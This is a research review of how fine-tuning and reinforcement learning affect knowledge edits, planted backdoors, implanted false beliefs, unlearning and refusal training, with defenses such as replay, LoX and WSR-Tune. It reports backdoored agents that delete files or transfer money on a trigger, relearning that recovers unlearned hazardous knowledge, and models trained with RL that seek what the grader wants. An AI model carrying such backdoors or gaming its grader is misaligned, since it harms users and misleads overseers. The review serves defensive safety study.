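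Fine-tuning can damage edits even when it leaves the edited layers unchanged. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the other layers of Llama 2, the success rate for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits fell from 100% to 60.3%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it from 100% to 57.8%. They report that both did more damage than fine-tuning every layer, which they say left the success rate at 90.55%. That comparison is probably a mistake, because 90.55% exactly matches a figure they give elsewhere for GPT2-XL, and Llama 2's results after fine-tuning every layer were between 48.6% and 56.9%. The fall to 60.3% doesn't depend on this comparison.

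The two studies may be compatible. Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only late layers, which left the edited weights and everything before them unchanged, so the key for each edited fact stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues presumably fine-tuned layers before the edit, which could change the key so that it no longer triggered the edit. An edit stored in one part of the network therefore still depends on much of the rest.

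### Edits that lasted

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a similar kind of edit to plant backdoors in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The backdoors still worked on 85% to 100% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning on all the clean training data for the task, and on 82% to 99.9% after general instruction tuning. Backdoors planted by ordinary training on the same few examples worked on at most 44% of triggered inputs after task fine-tuning, although some had barely worked to begin with.

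These backdoors probably behaved differently from edited facts because their triggers were rare, with keys that had little in common with the keys in the later training data. Wen and Zhang also kept their edited subjects out of the fine-tuning data, but a Microsoft product's name has a lot in common with the names of other products.

Rare triggers may not be essential. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted AlphaEdit to plant ten ownership fingerprints that look like ordinary phrases, such as "INITIAL RELEASE". Between 94% and 100% of the fingerprints survived full fine-tuning or LoRA on 15,000 to 52,000 instructions. One of the four models was Llama 2 7B, on which AlphaEdit did so badly in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so AlphaEdit's edits aren't necessarily fragile. However, *FPEdit* planted only ten edits, whereas Cheng and colleagues made at least 100, and it tested them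 with the exact phrases used to plant them. Wang, Liu and colleagues were also testing their own method.

### Beliefs built from many documents

If narrow, local edits are the problem, a developer could try to teach a new fact the way pretraining does. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, and the developer fine-tunes the target model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared this technique with AlphaEdit in *Believe It or Not* (2025). For each false fact, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, instead of the true 350°F.

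The resulting beliefs affected more than direct answers. A model that had learned the false baking temperature used it when writing code for a smart oven. Models kept most of the false beliefs when told that their training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests. Even with the new technique, beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were brittle.

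These experiments also tested whether varied phrasing matters. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, drawing them from a wider range of prompts hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it made models much better at applying the false fact to related problems. Giving AlphaEdit more phrasings of each claim produced no consistent improvement, so varied phrasing doesn't seem to make up for an edit being local. A small update can still implant strong beliefs, as a rank-1 LoRA did after ten passes through the documents. LoRA usually changes many layers, so a low-rank update isn't necessarily local.

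None of this shows that the beliefs would survive fine-tuning, because a belief can resist argument without resisting weight changes. The nearest evidence is from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, in which Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA on synthetic documents about invented companies and people. They trained it on a model that had only been pretrained, then added it to the post-trained version of the same model. Belief in the invented companies and people was about 98%, slightly higher than when they trained the post-trained model directly. The belief therefore held when the LoRA was combined with the weight changes from post-training. But the post-training didn't start from the altered weights, and if it had, it might have damaged the belief.

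Training on the finished model also had worse side effects. Qwen3-14B originally gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. That rose to 55% after direct training on the documents, compared with 25% when Nutter and colleagues added the LoRA from the pretrained version. A developer implanting a protective falsehood would have to worry about such side effects. An attempt to implant false biology as a safeguard, discussed later, failed.

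The method used to train new facts into the weights may also affect retention. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one set of facts after another, and the model retained them better when it learned from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs. This fits the earlier evidence that on-policy training often causes less forgetting.

### A safeguard installed as a local change

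The edits that lasted best responded to a rare trigger or an exact phrase. A safeguard has to catch a wider range of requests, and, as with refusal, those requests overlap with a customer's data. Even if the customer's training doesn't change the edited weights, it can change the layers that supply their input. A developer who installs a safeguard as a small local change should expect benign fine-tuning to damage it, and should test it both before release and after fine-tuning.

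Losing an edit to fine-tuning might not always be dangerous. Suppose the edit makes a model wrong about one step of a hazardous procedure. If benign fine-tuning erases that edit the way it erased "Apple", the model may give another wrong answer instead of the true one.

There are better ways to recover the original facts than fine-tuning. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) tested whether switching off a single set of edited weights, called a mask, could undo many edits at once. The mask covered less than 10% of the edited weights but reversed over 80% of the edits used to find it and 70% of other edits, according to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* The original facts were still in the network. Edits made by the same method also seem to share a weakness, so an adversary who learned to undo a few of them could probably undo most of the rest.

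## Is a lost mechanism erased, masked or put to another use?

A mechanism that no longer shows in a model's answers is usually still in the network, at least in part. Fine-tuning may have masked it, connected it to a different output or adapted it to a new task. Fine-tuning can also erase a mechanism, but that is harder to prove. A masked mechanism is easy to restore, which helps a developer who wants a safeguard back but also helps anyone who wants to recover a harmful ability.

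### Telling them apart

The most direct test is to retrain the model briefly and measure how quickly the old behavior returns. Quick recovery means little without a control, because a capable model may also learn a simple behavior quickly from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning tests often lack a reliable baseline, so nobody can tell whether a given number of steps is fast or slow. The best control is a similar model that never had the behavior.

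Researchers can also probe the network's activations, which may reveal information that no longer appears in its answers. But probes can miss information too. They do badly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous subjects, even though the right prompts can still draw out the knowledge. Pruning, which sets chosen weights or neurons to zero, can be more informative. If removing a few neurons brings an old behavior back, those neurons must have been suppressing it.

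All these tests are better at showing that a mechanism survived than that it is gone. A failure to recover the mechanism may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong data or settings. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), retraining with one optimizer recovered nothing from any unlearned model, but retraining with another recovered unlearned content from the same kinds of model.

### Masked abilities

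The evidence for wrappers comes from small models that Jain and colleagues trained to count how often a letter, usually *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*. A model could get these right by counting *a* as before and adding one, and that seems to be what the models learned. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count *a* and made their answers for *b* less accurate. A probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the intermediate layers.

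Retraining gave more mixed evidence. Models that had often counted *b* in pretraining recovered the ability to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely counted *b*, where the wrapper was clearest, needed about 3,000 steps, only somewhat fewer than the 4,500 needed by a control that had never learned to count *a*. Fine-tuning did change the underlying computation when it combined a higher learning rate with data that offered no shortcut.

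Jain and colleagues also trained small language models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. Four of the six fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories. The other two fell to 12%, the same rate as a control model that was never trained on stories with twists. The table shows how often these two models and the control wrote twists as the researchers then trained all three to write them.

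| Training steps | First fine-tuned model | Second fine-tuned model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned twists faster, as the wrapper account predicts. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only 16 stories. If so, the gap between 56% and 31% is four stories. The training loss is better evidence, because it fell quickly in the fine-tuned models to a level the controls never reached.

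### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning is a harder test of this account, because its whole purpose is to remove something. Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. If Y is the answer to a question, θ is the weights of a model that learned it, and U is the unlearning method, then U has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly unlearned this, its weights should be no different from what they would have been if the year were 1949.

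Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. As in the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the retraining data didn't include the tested facts.

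The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, it was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods when unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. The methods had hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

Facts learned in fine-tuning gave a different result. When Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then had it unlearn them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays got 31.2% right after retraining, not much better than guessing among four choices, so almost none of the unlearned knowledge had come back. Unlearning can therefore erase some knowledge, but tests that use invented facts may make an unlearning method look better than it is.

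The researchers tested whether retraining would reveal facts they knew were hidden. They stored birthdays in the first half of a network's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to only 83%, so incomplete recovery doesn't show that the remaining knowledge is gone. The test could also miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

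Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge even when the retraining data include none of it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had models unlearn hazardous knowledge and then retrained them on general public text that didn't answer the test questions. GPT-4 graded the models' answers from 1 to 10. For one model, the average score rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after retraining, about the same as before unlearning.

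A simpler experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why. They had a model memorize lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then had it unlearn them. Retraining on text that ended in "Anthony" brought back "Mark" every time if the original data had repeated the pair seven times, 23% of the time with three repetitions, and never with one. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them. Retraining on gibberish brought back "Mark" only 9% of the time.

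Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found a much larger effect from unrelated data, which restored almost all of the original performance. How researchers test for recovery may explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but not its ability to complete sentences. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on text with similar sentence structure restores unlearned facts more effectively than retraining on text about the same topic, and varying the structure of the text used for unlearning suppresses the effect. Unrelated text could therefore restore knowledge because its sentences have a familiar form.

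Image classifiers allow the cleanest control because they are small enough to retrain from scratch without the data to be forgotten. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) had a classifier unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Its accuracy on them fell to about 50%, roughly the same as a classifier that had never seen them. They then trained it only on the pictures it was supposed to remember. With several unlearning methods, its accuracy on the 500 airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the same training left the classifier that had never seen them at about 50%.

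The vulnerable methods had barely changed the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that resistance to relearning increased with the distance between the original and unlearned weights, so they designed methods to increase that distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then retrains the classifier on the remaining pictures. Another rewards distance from the original weights during training. Both made the classifier much more resistant to relearning than earlier methods did, but also less accurate on new pictures.

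Distance may be a less reliable guide in language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that a model could resist retraining on the data it was meant to remember, yet recover most of the unlearned content when the retraining data also included some of that content. Two other recent methods do better when the retraining data include unlearned facts. With the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining on some of the facts recovered little beyond those facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used the test from Deeb and Roger and reported less recovery than with an earlier method, even when both models started from the same accuracy. Both papers tested their own methods, but their results suggest that the 88% recovery rate reflects the unlearning methods of 2024, not a fixed limit.

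### Reused circuits

Fine-tuning can also improve a mechanism that already exists. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave models sentences that placed seven objects in seven boxes, then asked what one box contained. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%.

The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that does this task in the original model. Some heads locate the right object's position in the text, others pass that position along, and a final group fetches the object's name. With every other head switched off, the original model still got 66% right, and the arithmetic models got 72% and 73%, almost 90% of their full performance. Random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right. The arithmetic models' own circuits had 175 heads, but they included most of the original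 72 and worked in the same way.

Prakash and colleagues also copied the outputs of the fetching heads from the arithmetic models into the original model. This alone raised the original's performance to the level of the fine-tuned models. The original and fine-tuned models must still have represented the information in much the same way, or the copied outputs would not have worked.

Prakash and colleagues studied a task that the original model could already do fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose math tasks that models did badly before fine-tuning. The components in the circuits stayed mostly the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much, and they conclude that fine-tuning builds new circuits. Some of that difference probably arises because a connection is lost when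 either of its ends is lost. If 10% of the components drop out of a circuit at random, about 19% of its connections go with them. The two studies also agree more than they seem to, since Prakash and colleagues mainly compared components. Fine-tuning may keep most components and change the connections between them, especially when the model has more to learn.

Refusal training seems to reuse existing circuits too. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), small models learned two copying tasks and then learned to refuse one of them. Refusal used the components that had mattered most for copying. When both tasks depended on the same components, the models began refusing the other task as well. *SafeEvo* located refusal circuits in full language models before any safety training.

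### Rerouted backdoors

Backdoors make it easier to separate recognition from action, because researchers can teach a model to announce that it has seen a trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues did this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), using a Qwen3-8B agent that handled files, email and bank accounts. The trigger was the user's location, network address, language or formal style. Each backdoor made the agent write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" and then take a harmful action.

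Huang and colleagues were testing a possible defense in which a developer who suspects an unknown backdoor plants a known one and then trains it away, hoping the unknown one disappears too. In 115 experiments, they planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and a different action from the first. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of these. The table shows what happened to the first backdoor in those 100, before the researchers tried to remove the second.

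| Outcome | Effect of the first trigger afterwards | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Original action under 5% of the time, recognition phrase under half the time | 56 |
| Rerouted | Original action 5% of the time or less, recognition phrase at least half the time | 19 |
| Partly kept | Anything in between | 10 |
| Fully kept | Original action at least half the time | 15 |

In eight of the 19 cases classed as "rerouted", the first trigger caused the second backdoor's action at least half the time. In the other 11, the agent still announced the trigger but usually took neither harmful action. Some agents classed as "erased" no longer wrote the phrase but still took the second action when they encountered the first trigger.

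The first backdoor never fully survived when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. Suppose French input makes the agent write "Language trigger detected!" and delete a file. Further training then adds a second backdoor that makes it write the same phrase after Japanese input and transfer money. Because the agent writes the same phrase before either action, the new training can replace the action that follows it, so French input now leads to a money transfer. Among the rerouted backdoors, this happened in six of ten pairs with the same trigger type and in two of nine with different types.

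The interference may depend on the shared phrase, which the researchers added. An attacker's backdoors would not necessarily have one, so two similar triggers might interfere less outside this experiment. A defender also wouldn't know which type of trigger to choose.

Whether the first backdoor survived depended heavily on how it was taught. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived well and planted them again, using example transcripts from another model. The new versions worked equally well at first, but planting the second backdoor erased four of them. A backdoor's initial success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will last.

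The researchers then trained away the second backdoor by pairing its trigger with harmless behavior. The harmful action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and fell to 1% or 2% in the other three. One version of this training taught the agent to announce the trigger and decline to act on it. In the three models for which the paper reports recognition, the agent still announced the trigger every time but no longer took the harmful action. Training can therefore change the action without removing recognition, though here it explicitly rewarded the agent for both announcing the trigger and declining to act.

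The rate of the first backdoor's action also ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs, but the second backdoor had already suppressed it in many of those runs before this stage. Backdoors planted together survived more often. When a model had two to four, planting another erased only 36% of them, although training away one known backdoor still removed 52 of the 60 others in the same models.

Huang and colleagues looked for remaining traces with J-lens, a tool that estimates which words an intermediate activation makes more likely in the output. In their example, the cleaned agent behaved normally when it encountered the original trigger, and ordinary words dominated the final layers. However, words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers. This is weak evidence that the agent still recognized the trigger, because the same kinds of words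 had also been prominent on harmless input before the cleaning, and the paper doesn't include results for the cleaned agent on harmless input.

All these experiments used one model and one test environment, so the proportions may not hold for other agents. The split between recognition and action is better supported, because Cao and colleagues used a different method and also found it for refusal in eight chat models.

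### What a passed test allows a developer to infer

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop doing something harmful, then gives it 300 test prompts, and the behavior never appears. If the prompts are a random sample of some kind of request, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for that kind of request is below about 1%, since (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That is useful to know about the current model, but it doesn't extend to triggers that the test left out, or to the same model after further training, as the backdoor that returned after pirate training showed.

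Test scores right after unlearning are also poor predictors of what will come back. *UNO* (2025) found that image generators' resistance to relearning varied greatly between datasets and that their behavior right after unlearning didn't predict this resistance. Internal measurements may help. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a measure of how far unlearning had changed a model's internal structure correlated with later recovery (rank correlation 0.65), but across only 11 versions of one model. The same study warns that a model may resist relearning just because unlearning has wrecked it.

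Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should therefore also test copies retrained on several kinds of data. If the harmful behavior returns much faster than it appears in a model that never had it, the original training masked it. If it doesn't return, the developer has learned only that those attempts failed to restore it.

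## What can a developer who controls the later training do?

A developer who wants a model to stay safe through further training can choose the data, the loss function, which weights can change and the order of the stages. Good choices preserve most refusals through a short fine-tuning run, usually with little drop in accuracy. Evidence about long reinforcement learning runs is scarcer and less encouraging.

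### Replaying safety examples

The simplest method is replay, which mixes harmful requests paired with refusals into the new data. The model then minimizes

L = L_task + λL_safe

where λ is the weight given to the safety examples. By the earlier first-order approximation, one small training step changes the safety loss by

ΔL_safe ≈ −η(∇L_safe · ∇L_task) − ηλ‖∇L_safe‖²

The new task can make the first term positive, which raises the safety loss, but the second term always lowers it. If the inner product is −2 and ‖∇L_safe‖² is 4, a step without replay raises the safety loss by 2η, and a λ of 0.5 cancels the increase. Replay also adjusts automatically, because its gradient is small while the model refuses reliably and grows as the refusals weaken.

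Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, compared replay with a method of their own that strengthens refusal before the fine-tuning starts. They take the change ΔW that safety training made to each weight matrix, split it into components ordered by size, and amplify the largest k:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α Proj_k(ΔW)

With the paper's settings, k = 6 and α = 1.25, the six largest components become 2.25 times as large. Suppose safety training had moved a matrix by 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. Amplifying only the larger component would give 6.75 and 0.5. If fine-tuning then took 2.5 off the first direction, 4.25 would remain, compared with 0.5 without the amplification.

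The researchers gave Llama-2-7B its safety training themselves, then fine-tuned it on five kinds of data. For replay, they added 2.5% safety examples to the ordinary datasets, three safety examples to the openly harmful dataset and one to the identity-changing dataset. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning.

| Later training data | No defense | Replay | LoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 11% | 0% | 0% |
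| Dolly | 52% | 0% | 7% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 4% | 9% |
| Identity-changing examples | 84.3% | 14% | 42.3% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 57% | 9% |

Replay did at least as well as LoX on ordinary data, which is what a cooperative developer would normally use. Both lowered math accuracy by less than one point, from 37.07% without a defense to 36.31% with replay and 36.47% with LoX. Replaying three refusals did little against openly harmful data, where LoX was far better. LoX also doesn't need the later trainer's help. Perin and colleagues report both 11% and 15% for what seems to be the same undefended math run, so differences of a few points mean little.

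They also found that more safety training beforehand helped. After fine-tuning on math, the attack success rate was 33% for a model trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% for one trained on 65,600. Ji and colleagues had found that models with more safety training ended up less safe, but their later training used unsafe examples.

Replay can also make a model less safe. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned chat models on math and tested them with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Replay lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's average attack success rate from 20.78% to 13.55%, but raised Qwen-2.5-7B's from 3.62% to 6.66% and Gemma-2-9B's from 5.37% to 8.47%. One possible reason is that the refusals in the data differed from the ones Qwen and Gemma would have written, so training on them disturbed behavior that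 was already better. Replaying a model's own refusals might avoid this.

### Penalizing change

Elastic weight consolidation needs old examples only once, to measure how much each weight matters. Later training then minimizes

L = L_task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the new training and Fᵢ is its Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log probability of the model's outputs.

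In the earlier network with two weights, a and b, the old loss has a curvature of 100 along a and 1 along b. If the new task's loss is ½(a + b − 1)², changing either weight can reduce it. Plain gradient descent from zero moves both weights to 0.5, and the old loss rises to about 12.6. With the penalty and λ = 0.1, training settles at about a = 0.009 and b = 0.90. The old loss rises to only 0.41, while the new loss still falls from 0.5 to 0.004.

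This works because the new task can use *b* instead. If the task specifically needed *a*, the penalty could only trade one loss against the other. That could happen with refusal, which shares many weights with ordinary abilities. The penalty also relies on measurements taken at the starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues found that these predict forgetting over a whole training run only moderately well.

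A developer can instead penalize changes in the model's outputs:

L = L_task + β E[KL(p_old(·|x) ‖ p_new(·|x))]

where β is the strength of the penalty and the average runs over a chosen set of prompts x. If the old model refused a request with probability 0.99, a fall to 0.95 costs about 0.025 and a fall to 0.5 costs about 0.64, so the penalty tolerates small changes and resists large ones. The choice of prompts matters a lot. A penalty measured only on insurance questions does little to protect the answer about robbing a bank. The prompts should include harmful requests, but nobody has to write refusals for them because the old model supplies the target. The penalty that Qi and colleagues put on the first five tokens worked in a similar way, and it prevented most of the damage from harmful fine-tuning.

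Too strong a constraint stops the model from learning the new task. Lisa, a method that alternates between safety and task data and penalizes large weight changes between the two, cut the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20.78% to 9.95% in tests by Kim and colleagues. But the model's math accuracy was only 14.40%, compared with 41.17% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the Qwen model, Lisa didn't reduce accuracy, but it didn't improve safety either.

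### Restricting which directions can change

Freezing the weights most important for safety did little to preserve safety behavior in experiments by Wei and colleagues. Kim and colleagues think this is because the behavior is spread over many weights, so training can still disturb it through the unfrozen ones. Their method, WSR-Tune, first rewrites the weights in coordinates where the behavior is more concentrated.

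Suppose a layer has the weights (3, 1) and harmful requests always produce the input (1, 1). The output is 3 + 1 = 4. If a developer freezes the 3 and training changes the 1 to 0, the output falls to 3. The developer can instead describe the weights by their sum and difference, freeze the sum, and train the difference. Training could then turn (3, 1) into (2, 2), which still gives 4 for the harmful input. For the input (1, −1), the output changes from 2 to 0, so the layer can still learn.

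For a real layer with weight matrix W, WSR-Tune does this in four steps:

1. Run the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and collect the layer's input activations in a matrix H.
2. Decompose HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they appear in those activations.
3. Rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU. This is a reparameterization: the layer computes the same outputs as before but responds differently to training.
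4. Freeze the 10% of the numbers in W̃ with the largest gradients on the safety data, and train the rest.

The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on math. All figures are percentages, and an attack counts as a success if the answer doesn't begin with a refusal phrase.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, WSR-Tune | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
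| Llama-2-7B | 20.78 | 6.90 | 41.17 | 38.99 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.04 | 1.35 | 45.94 | 49.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.65 | 6.40 | 21.52 | 22.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.28 | 5.62 | 12.12 | 13.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.62 | 2.68 | 67.32 | 70.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.37 | 4.99 | 69.75 | 70.81 |

Only the two oldest models improved greatly. The others complied with few attacks even after ordinary fine-tuning, so they had less room to improve.

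It is also unclear how much the new coordinates contribute. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing important weights in the ordinary coordinates already lowered the attack success rate to 9.17%, with an accuracy of 40.41%. Using the new coordinates lowered attack success by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. The new coordinates helped more in a Llama-2-7B that the researchers had safety-trained themselves. With 10% of that model's weights frozen, the attack success rate was 33.95% in the ordinary coordinates and 14.67% in the new ones.

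Other restrictions left models less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. SN-Tune, which freezes neurons it identifies as critical for safety, left Llama-3.1-8B with an attack success rate of 54.35%, compared with 9.28% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of these differences may come from the learning rates, which strongly affect forgetting and which Kim and colleagues chose separately for each method. Adding WSR-Tune to replay lowered the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 13.55% to 9.53% and slightly improved accuracy.

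### Repairing a model afterwards

A company that sells fine-tuning may receive data with harmful examples hidden among ordinary ones, and can try to repair the model before the customer uses it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, do this by changing only two layers. To choose them, they slightly strengthen or weaken each layer of the original model and count how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing time. They pick the layer that increases refusals most when strengthened and the one that reduces them most.

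After the customer's fine-tuning, they train a LoRA on those two layers, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers. For each new request, the system compares the model's internal representation of it with those of known harmful and harmless requests, and switches the LoRA on only if the request looks more like the harmful ones.

When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, the repair cut Llama-3.1-8B's share of unsafe answers from 11.40% to zero, and the model's accuracy at classifying movie reviews stayed at 92.43%. Mistral-7B's share fell from 49.40% to 0.10%, and its accuracy changed only from 95.18% to 95.07%. The repair still worked on Llama when 90% of the data was harmful.

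In most of the tests, accuracy was identical to two decimal places before and after the repair, probably because the switch sent nearly every test question to the unrepaired model. Movie reviews are easy to tell apart from requests for help with a crime, but questions from a customer who works on fraud detection or toxicology would be harder. The method also depends on the model still recognizing harm, and Cao and colleagues found that it usually does. Because the repair leaves the damaged weights unchanged, anyone who has them can run the model without the LoRA. This kind of repair therefore suits a model that stays on the provider's servers.

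### Does good behavior outlast reinforcement learning?

All of these tests used fairly short fine-tuning. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that, on balance, reinforcement learning (RL) now uses more computing power than pretraining, with large runs using over 10,000 graphics processors for weeks, although pretraining was by far the largest stage in Olmo 3. Any safety behavior a developer trains before the RL stage has to survive that stage.

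Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe what happens to a trait during RL with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The last term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because the same text always gets the same score. Suppose a model admits uncertainty in 20% of its answers, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 0.9. The covariance is −0.02, so the trait falls to 18%, even if the reward has nothing to do with uncertainty.

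Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They rewarded correct answers to arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggestion, and measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. However, the researchers get ω by comparing the model before and after each step, so a developer can use the equation to trace a change but not to predict whether a safeguard will last.

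Forecasting the effects of later training requires a theory of which behaviors RL favors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training favors reward-seeking, in which a model works out what earns reward and does it. A habit that helps only with spreadsheets is reinforced only on spreadsheet tasks, while looking for what the grader checks can earn reward on any task. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is diverse enough. If so, honesty would be vulnerable wherever it earns less reward than pleasing the grader.

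The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run without safety training, and found that later versions sided more with what they believed the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result.

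Some researchers try to protect good behavior by training it much earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Models trained on more text about well-behaved AI systems behaved better, even after SFT and DPO, and adding this text only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. Later benign fine-tuning wore away the effects of post-training and moved the models back towards their rates of misbehavior before post-training, which was an improvement for models trained on only positive text about AI. These results are consistent with the pull towards earlier training that Ji and colleagues proposed, but SFT and DPO are a much milder test than a long RL run.

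OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a harder test, in which researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on the same kind of documents and then put it through a close imitation of OpenAI's own post-training, including RL. Some differences between models trained with and without the documents lasted in multiple-choice and chat tests, but the models were indistinguishable when they acted as agents. The effects lasted best on questions that resembled the documents, and in tests that differed from them, additional RL had more effect than the early training did. The documents came from only about three days of work on a narrow question, and one of the researchers behind them expects that better ones could have much more effect on agents.

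A developer can also reward good behavior during RL itself, an approach similar to replay. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's RL data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary RL, this model did better on 44 of 53 other tests and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations gave no significant improvement, so the reward mattered more than the topics.

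The researchers then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without RL. On a health test, where the new data taught the bad behavior directly, the two models' scores fell by 0.31 and 0.35. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison can't separate the effect of the rewarded traits from that of RL in general. They also didn't test whether the good behavior would survive more capability RL. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main improvements in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results with other models.

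### Safety training last, and a test for every version

If later training weakens safety, a developer can repeat the safety training at the end. This often takes little data, since Zheng and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples. But it corrects only what the safety data cover. Retraining a model to refuse requests about robberies won't necessarily stop it from cheating on coding tasks if it learned to do so during RL, and *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can miss a behavior that appears only in certain situations. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, which introduces a lab that studies this problem, argues that misalignment from capability RL may be hard to remove afterwards. A customer could also weaken safety again by training the model after the developer has finished.

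Every new version also needs its own safety test, because even the random seed can change how much refusal survives. The test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. It should also include tasks where the model acts as an agent, because OpenAI's results differed between chat and agent tasks.

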